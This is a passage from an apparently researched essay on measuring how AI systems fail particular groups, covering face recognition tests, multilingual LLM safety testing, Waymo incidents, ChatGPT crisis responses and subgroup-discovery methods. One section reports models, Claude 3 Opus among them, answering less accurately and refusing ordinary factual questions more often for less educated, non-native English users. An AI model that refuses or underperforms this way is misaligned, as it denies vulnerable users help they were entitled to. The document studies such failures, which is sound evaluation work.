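These figures come from thousands of searches, but the test included only 60 Black women, each of whom appeared in several photographs. A woman who happened to resemble someone in the database could produce repeated false positives, so the true rate might be some way from 9.9%. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference from 0.4%.

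The laboratory counts a system as equitable if there is no difference between groups, if the difference isn't statistically significant, or if it doesn't matter in practice to the people concerned. The second condition is too generous, because almost any difference will fail to reach significance if the test is small enough.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. That setting can't be the 0.9 threshold, where the figure was 91.9%. The department acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer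 potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep using the biased one. For investigators, a longer list means a better chance of finding someone, but it harms the people wrongly put on it.

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the software was also old. Cognitec released that version in 2020 and had updated it several times since. The Home Office has bought a replacement and reports that an independent test of it found no significant variation between groups at some settings. That is plausible, since an earlier test of a different police system, welcomed by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, found no significant variation at thresholds of 0.6 and above.

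### The same request in ten languages

To compare how a language model treats different groups, auditors can give it the same prompt in different languages or with different details about the person asking.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the largest official exercise of the first kind, a joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. Singapore led it, with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Kenya, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They tested two openly available models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

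The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the pattern varied with the kind of harm. A single safety score for each language would therefore hide differences, as would a single score for each model. The test's 6,000 prompts are also spread over ten languages and five categories, which leaves an average of only 120 for each combination.

Grading the answers was the harder problem. Both people and another language model judged them, and the automated grader was not equally reliable in every language. Grading errors can reverse a comparison. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in each of two languages, and the grader catches 90% of them in the first and 60% in the second. The published rates would be 9% and 6%, so the second language would look safer because the grader missed more unsafe answers. The small female dummy's chest sensor had the same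 problem. The institutes called for clearer instructions to human graders and translations that fit the local culture.

Translation creates a problem that face tests don't have. A prompt about a crime or a medicine may sound natural in English but stilted in Telugu, and a model may react to the odd wording. If so, the auditors have changed the task along with the group. Native speakers can write prompts from scratch to avoid this, but then the two sets no longer quite match in content. Neither method seems to solve the problem fully, so it is probably best to run both.

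### The same question from different people

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small version of Llama 3 the same questions while varying the description of the user. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, one of science knowledge and one of common misconceptions, and put a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies differed in the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin.

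The models answered less accurately when the user was less educated or less fluent in English, and accuracy fell most for users who were both. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. Refusing had no safety benefit because these were ordinary factual questions with known correct answers.

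All three models are long out of date, and current ones may behave differently. The design is still worth copying because an auditor can simply add the biographies to any existing test and run it again. Its weakness is that few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their schooling. A model might respond differently when only a user's spelling and grammar suggest their level of education.

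Some groups need different treatment, so giving them the same answers as everyone else is a failure. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) studied the financial and health advice that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to users with different levels of vulnerability. Graders scored the safety of the answers out of seven. Answers to highly vulnerable users scored about 5 from graders who knew nothing about the user, but the same answers scored about 3 from graders who knew about the user.

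Kempermann and colleagues found that scores did not improve significantly when prompts included the details people said they would actually disclose about their situation. The study was exploratory, but it raises a difficulty for audits that hold the task fixed and compare error rates, because they need one definition of an error. Advice to try a strict diet may be fine for most people and dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, but a grader who sees only the text will mark it as safe in both cases.

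### A group defined by clothing

In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published an audit of automatic emergency braking. Its researchers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, towards an adult pedestrian dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothing, which ranged from plain dark clothes to reflective strips and a reflective jacket.

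The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. The Honda and Mazda did worse when the dummy wore reflective material, which is meant to make people easier for drivers to see. Roadworkers and emergency crews often have to wear it, so they may get less protection from these systems than people in dark clothes.

To identify this group, a tester had to think about how the system detects people and notice that bright strips could break up the human outline it relies on. A list of protected characteristics would not have led a tester to the group. The Subaru's result shows that a carmaker could already build a system that coped with the strips. The test covered only three models, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

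### From a difference in a test to harm in use

Each of these audits shows that a particular version of a system did worse for one group than for another on a particular set of cases. How often this harms people depends on factors that the auditors held fixed or left out.

Critics of NIST's tests, for example, have argued that its photographs are too good, and that real ones are darker and blurrier. NIST replies that large gaps in false matches appear even with excellent photographs. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the problem is an artifact of the tests or doesn't show up in them. But a police force can't learn from it how large the gap is on its own security footage, and NIST accepts that poor images may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm.

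The British test also searched far fewer photographs than the police do, about 180,000 compared with around 19 million. If false positives grow in proportion to the database, as they do for many algorithms, a threshold that produced none in the test could produce many in use. The groups in the police database are also unequal in size, which changes who appears in the results.

A trained operator and an investigating officer are both supposed to check every match before anyone acts on it, and the Home Office relies on them to keep the software's bias out of investigations. They may well catch most false matches, but they may also trust the computer, particularly when it returns a face that looks like the suspect's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked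 to false matches as of March 2026, so such checks do sometimes fail. The National Physical Laboratory's test did not include human review. Its 9.9% is the rate at which searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned someone else's face, and nobody has measured how many of those matches an officer would believe.

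## Deployed AI systems: failures that appear in use

Auditors can test only the situations that somebody thought of in advance, but deployed systems also encounter unexpected ones, and they are used so often that a one-in-a-million failure keeps happening. Observing a system in use also shows how people respond to its output, such as a detective who trusts a match the system reports. Audits usually leave these people out.

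Observers often can't calculate a failure rate for a particular group. This requires the number of failures in the group and the number of times the system could have failed that group, and often nobody has recorded one or the other. A robotaxi company logs every mile but may not publish how often its cars encounter a stopped school bus. A chatbot company may not know which of its users are children. Many failures become public only because a camera recorded them or someone went to court.

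### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports its crashes alongside an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than expected from human drivers (about 182 instead of 1,023, calculated from the published rates) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about three instead of 58).

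Waymo also sorts most of the injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles moving sideways into each other | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
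| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Waymo did better than human drivers in every row, so in this breakdown the average doesn't hide any type of road user that its cars injure more often than human drivers do. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's total but only about a sixth of the human total. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the table can't show whether these were mostly other drivers running into its cars.

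The reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human drivers' crash rate, which is an estimated 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rates are 0.86 and 0.67.

The figures for human drivers are partly estimates, because many injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human count by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

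An independent IIHS study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found broadly similar results over about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. IIHS counted only 64 such driverless crashes across four cities, so the Austin result is probably based on very few. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

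### School buses and closed freeway lanes

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists a single media report as evidence.

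The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to review video from its own bus cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and that its bus drivers had reported none of them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The update made a rare situation more dangerous across the whole fleet, but crash statistics could not show this because no car hit anyone.

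Waymo had installed a fix for its school bus violations in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry a year later because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had improved its cars' behaviour and received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but a car is cited only if somebody records it passing a school bus and issues a ticket. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing.

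At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

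Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations for illegally passing stopped school buses that the Austin district reported that school year, according to School Bus Fleet. That doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer around buses, because there are far fewer of them. Suppose Waymo's cars committed 20 of 4,000 violations, or 0.5%. Their violation rate would be about half that of other vehicles if they made up 1% of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus, but about five times that of other vehicles if they made up 0.1%. Comparing the rates requires a count of those encounters, which the published incident totals don't include.

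Waymo cars also failed on freeways. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they drove into construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and that seven drove between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo decided on a recall in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. As with the school buses, a rule sensible in ordinary traffic could cause the wrong action in an unusual situation. In May, Waymo had also filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping.

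On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to drive around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state then barred the company from freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also stopped using freeways in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, two of them in California. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had recalled all 4,488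 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

These failures are consistent with Waymo's 82% average reduction in injury crashes. That figure covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles for a comparison, and a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child doesn't affect it. Even a dozen injury crashes from these failures on those streets would have lowered the reduction only from 82% to 81%. The average is therefore good evidence about the safety of ordinary trips, but almost none about the safety of road crews or children getting off a bus.

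Waymo's published table has one row for pedestrians of all ages, so it doesn't show whether the company's cars protect children as well as adults. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, which led to a separate investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo also doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths, saying it has not yet driven enough miles for one.

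### ChatGPT users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The shares in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the minimum given in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

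| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. If ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users, the same shares would come to 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million people.

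An ordinary quality score would barely change even if ChatGPT responded badly to every message that showed signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI found such signs, explicit or implicit, in 0.05% of messages, so these failures would raise the overall failure rate by at most 0.05 percentage points.

The estimates are uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI explains that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag people who are not in crisis. For example, if 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, a detector that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag 150 people. That matches the published 0.15%, but nearly half of those flagged would be false alarms, and the detector would have missed 20 people at risk. The estimates also aren't broken down by age or language, and they don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

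The rate at which ChatGPT fails these people is even harder to establish. OpenAI tested the October version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that the model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the August version. On a similar set about psychosis, mania and delusions, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate on the suicide and self-harm test can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate weekly failures.

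That choice also makes the improvement look larger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health test around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. If testers pick cases because an old model failed on them, a new model that is no better overall will tend to score higher, since it will fail on somewhat different cases. The rise from 27% to 92% is too large for this effect to explain easily, but it probably overstates the gain.

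OpenAI published only a relative figure for real conversations, an estimated 65% fall in responses that didn't fully meet its standard. That would leave 3.5% of responses falling short if 10% had before the update, or 0.35% if 1% had. The difference matters because more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad response. Clinicians who graded the same answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

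Short tests can also miss failures in long conversations. This matters because someone in a crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours, and a test made of single questions would leave that conversation out. OpenAI had previously described very long conversations as a weak point for its safeguards, and it built a separate test from long exchanges that seemed likely to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in those exchanges.

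### Children and the state lawsuits

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. By October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and Florida had become the first state to sue it.

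Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia then sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. The states claim that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also claims ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents.

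OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that it had built stronger protections for young people than many other AI products, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits on subjects such as suicide and sex. The Associated Press notes that all of the states' allegations may predate that release. The states replied that the new version was not clearly less dangerous. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's online safety, reported in October that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

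A product for teenagers protects only those whom OpenAI can identify as teenagers. If OpenAI mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, it will give that child the safeguards meant for adults and count any failure among adults.

Like NHTSA's air bag investigations, the lawsuits can show in detail what happened in each case, because a saved conversation records exactly what ChatGPT wrote. But the air bag investigators could rule out other causes of death because the crashes were so mild, which is rarely possible with a suicide. The person may have been in danger before the first message, and may also have received good advice in other conversations. Courts can decide whether OpenAI was negligent or misleading in particular cases, but estimating a failure rate for minors would require a sample of their conversations, including those that went well.

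### Wrongful arrests after a face match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search had matched a blurred security image to his old driving licence photograph. Williams held the image beside his face to show that it was someone else. He learned that software was involved only when a detective said the computer must have got it wrong.

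Other cases followed a similar pattern. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 for a crime committed when he was about 30 miles away. Police in Georgia held Randal Reid for nearly a week in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. Hers was the sixth such case to become public, and all six people were Black. By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine cases.

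No comparable aggregate exists for these systems in use. Makers and police forces can point to high accuracy in tests, but a wrongful arrest also depends on what officers do with the match. Detroit's police chief blamed Woodruff's arrest on poor investigative work rather than the software. He was partly right, since officers in several cases skipped simple checks, but the software also weakened the usual safeguard of witness identification. In both the Williams and Woodruff cases, police put the matched photograph into a line-up. A face search finds people who look like the suspect, so a witness may well pick an innocent lookalike. The witness's choice then seems to confirm the match, although both rest on the same resemblance.

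The list is good evidence that such arrests happen and of how they happen. It can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many arrests in the United States have followed a face search. Police don't always tell defendants that they used one, and someone who pleads guilty may never find out. The known cases probably over-represent people with a solid alibi and a determined lawyer.

The list of wrongful arrests also can't show by itself that the software fails Black people at a higher rate in police work. If police ran 900 searches for Black suspects and 100 for white suspects, and 1% of the searches for each group led to a wrongful arrest, the list would name nine Black people and one white person even though the rates were equal. The imbalance in searches was even greater in Detroit, where police in 2023 were running about 125 a year, almost all for Black men.

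There is still good reason to suspect that the rates differ by race, because many algorithms made more false matches on Black faces in NIST's tests. Even if the rates were equal, Black residents of Detroit would still suffer nearly all the wrongful arrests, partly because of where the police choose to use the software. A more accurate algorithm would reduce that harm without spreading it more evenly.

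Detroit settled with Williams in 2024. Its police can no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. The city also agreed to review every case since 2017 in which its police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. This review includes correct arrests and those that nobody challenged, so it could produce a failure rate, which can't be calculated from a list of lawsuits.

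## Choosing which groups to test

An evaluator testing a system before release must decide in advance which groups to examine because, unlike Detroit's police, the evaluator has no files of past cases to review.

Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, six age bands, five skin tones and 20 languages make 1,200 groups, such as Tamil-speaking women in their thirties with the darkest skin tone. One more yes-or-no trait would double the total. An evaluator can test broader groups instead, which takes far fewer test cases if the test set is well balanced.

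| Groups with separate results | Number of groups | Cases needed for at least 100 in each |
|---|---|---|
| Each trait alone | 33 | 2,000 |
| Every pair of traits | 312 | 12,000 |
| All four traits together | 1,200 | 120,000 |

Testing pairs of traits, such as skin tone and gender, would have revealed the high error rates that Gender Shades found for darker-skinned women. But the results for younger darker-skinned women would partly hide a fault that affects only older ones. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) see no clear ideal point at which to stop dividing groups, partly because traits such as language often vary continuously.

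Evaluators can narrow the choice in four main ways. They can copy the mix of people who use the system, test the extremes, start from the cause of harm, or search the data for failures.

### Copying the mix of users

A random sample of real requests gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. It may also include situations that nobody would have thought to test. But it will include few rare cases. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five of them.

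Developers often call a test sample "representative". Bergman and colleagues argue that the word means little until the developer says what and whom the sample represents. They imagine a program that detects hate speech in Portuguese, an official language in ten countries. A random sample of social media posts would come overwhelmingly from Brazil. A program tested on it might misread *bicha*, which means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. Counting the posts from Mozambique twice would not help much, because it adds no new words or situations.

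Bergman and colleagues recommend choosing the groups first, then covering the range of things each group says or encounters, even if a small group needs more cases than a large one. Few dataset builders seem to work this way. In a sample of 32 papers from a leading 2022 conference on AI datasets, three explicitly considered groups when building their data, while eight claimed that the data was diverse.

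Choosing test groups to match a system's users can also leave out the people the system puts at risk. When police officers run a face search, for example, the person at risk is whoever appears in the photograph.

### People who don't use the system yet

A sample of users leaves out everyone who has not started using the system. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey from June 2025 in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. When the researchers recruited 500 Americans through a website that developers use to find paid testers, fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. The two questions differ slightly, and the 66% is probably out of date, but neither explains a gap this large.

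In a separate survey of 230 people, those who rarely or never used chatbots were more than four times as likely as regular users to rank physical tasks among their three most important. They were also 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Interviewees wanted help with pensions, insurance and medical websites, and one had left a degree course partly because they were uncomfortable with computers. A test built from chat logs would contain few requests like these, and a developer could wrongly conclude that there was little demand for them.

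Zhou and colleagues recruited online and in English, so they too will have missed the people least able to use a computer. The differences they found are still a good reason to interview people outside the user base before writing a test. The test's mix of people also needs updating as more of those people start using the system.

Simulated respondents are a poor substitute for asking people who have never used a chatbot, even when those people are hard to recruit. Some companies offer these respondents, which are language models told to answer as a person of a given age or background. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a firm in this field, warn in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that such samples can match a population's average answer while misrepresenting groups within it. The simulated answers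 also vary too little and are less accurate for populations with little training data, which may well include people who have never used a chatbot.

### Testing the extremes

Two tests can cover a whole range of people if the risk behaves well between them. Let r(x) be the risk for a person of size x. If risk only rises or only falls between two tested sizes a and b, then for everyone in between

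r(x) ≤ the larger of r(a) and r(b)

The rule also holds if risk is lowest somewhere in the middle. NHTSA's "bookend" choice of dummies relies on this reasoning. Testing the extremes of age also makes sense for face recognition, since NIST found more false matches among the old and the very young.

Testing only the youngest and oldest age bands and the lightest and darkest skin tones would also reduce the 1,200 cells to 160. All 20 languages would remain, because languages have no natural order.

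Testing only the two ends of a range fails when risk peaks in the middle. A chatbot might recognise a nine-year-old from the way the child writes and correctly treat a 40-year-old as an adult, but mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. It would pass tests at both ends. Evaluators can check for this by adding a few tests in the middle, which costs much less for software than for cars.

Testers also have to know which trait to test at its extreme. A tester who varied only body size would not have learned that some emergency braking systems fail on pedestrians in reflective clothing.

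### Starting from the cause of harm

An evaluator can choose groups by working backwards from the harm, asking what has to go wrong for someone to be hurt and who is most often in that position. Closeness to the air bag, for example, identified the people at risk much better than sex or height did.

The same reasoning works for AI systems. If a chatbot's safeguards weaken during long conversations, the group to test is people who talk to it for hours, whatever their age or sex. After Waymo learned that its software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, the natural next step was to list other situations where a car must stop for an unusual reason. Such a list is easier to write in hindsight, but it would include police hand signals, over which Waymo later issued a recall.

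Looking for causes can also correct a misleading comparison between groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that NIST found more missed matches for Asian faces than for Black or white ones, possibly because more time had passed between the paired photographs. If so, the group to test is people with old photographs. The paper warns against simply holding such factors constant, because a test in good light would miss a failure that affects dark skin mainly in poor light.

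This method is most useful when engineers understand the system, because it identifies both the group and the repair. It can't find a harm whose cause nobody has thought of. This is a serious limitation for AI models, because their developers often can't say why a model gave a particular answer.

### Searching the data for failures

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87, meaning it ranked a patient with a collapsed lung above one without it 87% of the time. A radiologist reviewing the missed cases noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

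The model scored 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and only 0.77 on those without one, apparently because it had learned to recognise the drain used to treat them. The overall score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had already been treated, but the untreated patients were the ones who needed a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contains important groups that nobody has labelled.

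Slice discovery uses software to look for groups on which a model often fails. A neural network first turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar images or texts get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups similar cases, often taking the model's errors into account, and picks out the clusters with high error rates. A person or another program describes what the cases in a cluster share, such as "no chest drain". The evaluator then collects fresh cases that fit the description and measures the error rate again.

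Evaluators need fresh data to check the groups an algorithm finds. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a clustering algorithm returns groups even when the population has none, and that testing those groups on the same data exaggerates their differences. Suppose a model fails on 10% of cases at random, and a program splits 1,000 cases into 50 groups of 20. There is nearly a 90% chance that at least one group will have a failure rate of 25% or more. However, splitting the data to set some aside may leave one part with no cases from a rare group.

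The search also misses many failing groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested its search method in 1,235 settings where the researchers already knew which group the model failed on. The method found 36% of those groups, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

People can also misread what the search finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 clusters of photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. They checked each guess on other photographs that fitted the description. People guessed correctly more often with slice discovery than with randomly chosen errors. But they often described the same cluster differently, and a description that fitted most of the photographs was no more likely to be right than one that fitted fewer. For example, even if every photograph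 in a cluster shows a snowy road, the detector may still handle most snowy roads well.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which comments to have labelled as belonging to a group. On a set of toxic comments, it needed only 2% to 10% of the available group labels to get competitive results. It learned groups such as comments about women or Christians from a few hundred labels, but had more trouble with groups based on how readers reacted. People had defined all of these groups in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can find a group nobody had thought of.

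### Hidden groups in 223,228 chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most thorough recent test of slice discovery in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on 178,684 chest X-rays, used another 22,263 to find groups, and measured the results on a further 22,281. Their search combined the model's predictions with image features from a general-purpose network and found 15 groups, each with between 223 and 4,354 test images.

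Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race and other findings on the X-ray. The table shows some of the discovered groups. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it cleared.

| Group | What set it apart | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
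|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| A5 | Model nearly always predicted an enlarged heart | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A10 | Pacemakers and high model scores, among other things | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A0 | Heavier patients and men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A14 | Support devices such as tubes, otherwise unexplained | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| A6 | Unexplained | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

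The model's accuracy on A0 was slightly above its overall accuracy, but it detected only about one in ten of the group's enlarged hearts (interval 0% to 20%). Most people in the group had normal hearts, so the model scored well by classifying nearly everyone as normal. Accuracy is itself an aggregate metric, so it can hide a failure even within a single group.

The search method creates part of the spread. The algorithm sorted images partly by the model's predictions, and a group made up almost entirely of positive predictions will have high sensitivity and low specificity. Measuring the groups on fresh images guards against chance differences but doesn't remove this effect. The effect probably explains much of A5's result, but less of A0's, because unusual model scores were not among the features that distinguished A0.

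Bissoto and colleagues used one of the best-labelled collections of chest X-rays available, but they could not link group A6 strongly to any recorded characteristic. Group A5's scores stayed high after they accounted for every recorded factor. Two other groups, A4 and A14, had similar descriptions but differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

If a hospital can't describe a group, it can still run the sorting algorithm on each new patient and send those in the group to a specialist. But doctors can't recognise these patients without the algorithm, and a regulator can't easily write a rule to protect them.

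The groups also depend on the tools used to find them. When the team replaced the general-purpose network with one trained on biomedical material, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung disease, compared with none before. *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds that the number of groups strongly affects the results, and that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so a search based on the networks' features may miss failures caused by how a machine took the picture.

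This kind of search is best at finding failures in the data that nobody has labelled, but it can't find people who are missing from the data.

### The worst group of a given size

Another approach asks how badly a system could treat any group above a certain size, without naming the group in advance. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the result as

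W(α) = the highest average loss over any group that makes up at least a share α of the population

where loss is a measure of error, such as the failure rate. The evaluator chooses which recorded traits may define a group, estimates the expected loss for each combination of them, and averages over the worst-off share α.

In the earlier example, an update cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% for the group that makes up 98% of the population and raised it from 20% to 30% for the other 2%. If α is 5%, the worst possible group contains the whole small group plus 3% of the population from the large one. After the update, this worst group's failure rate is (2 × 30% + 3 × 0.5%) / 5 = 12.3%.

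| Minimum share α | W(α) before the update | W(α) after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| 100% (everyone) | 1.38% | 1.09% |

The update improves the overall rate but makes W(α) worse for every minimum share below 42%. An evaluator can also fix the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest share for which every group at least that large is within the limit. With a limit of 10%, that share rose from 4.2% to 6.2% of the population after the update.

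Li and colleagues applied the method to four models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They set α at 5%, the share of patients who were in the smallest racial group and aged 50 or over. For all four models, losses for the worst-off 5% were up to six times the average.

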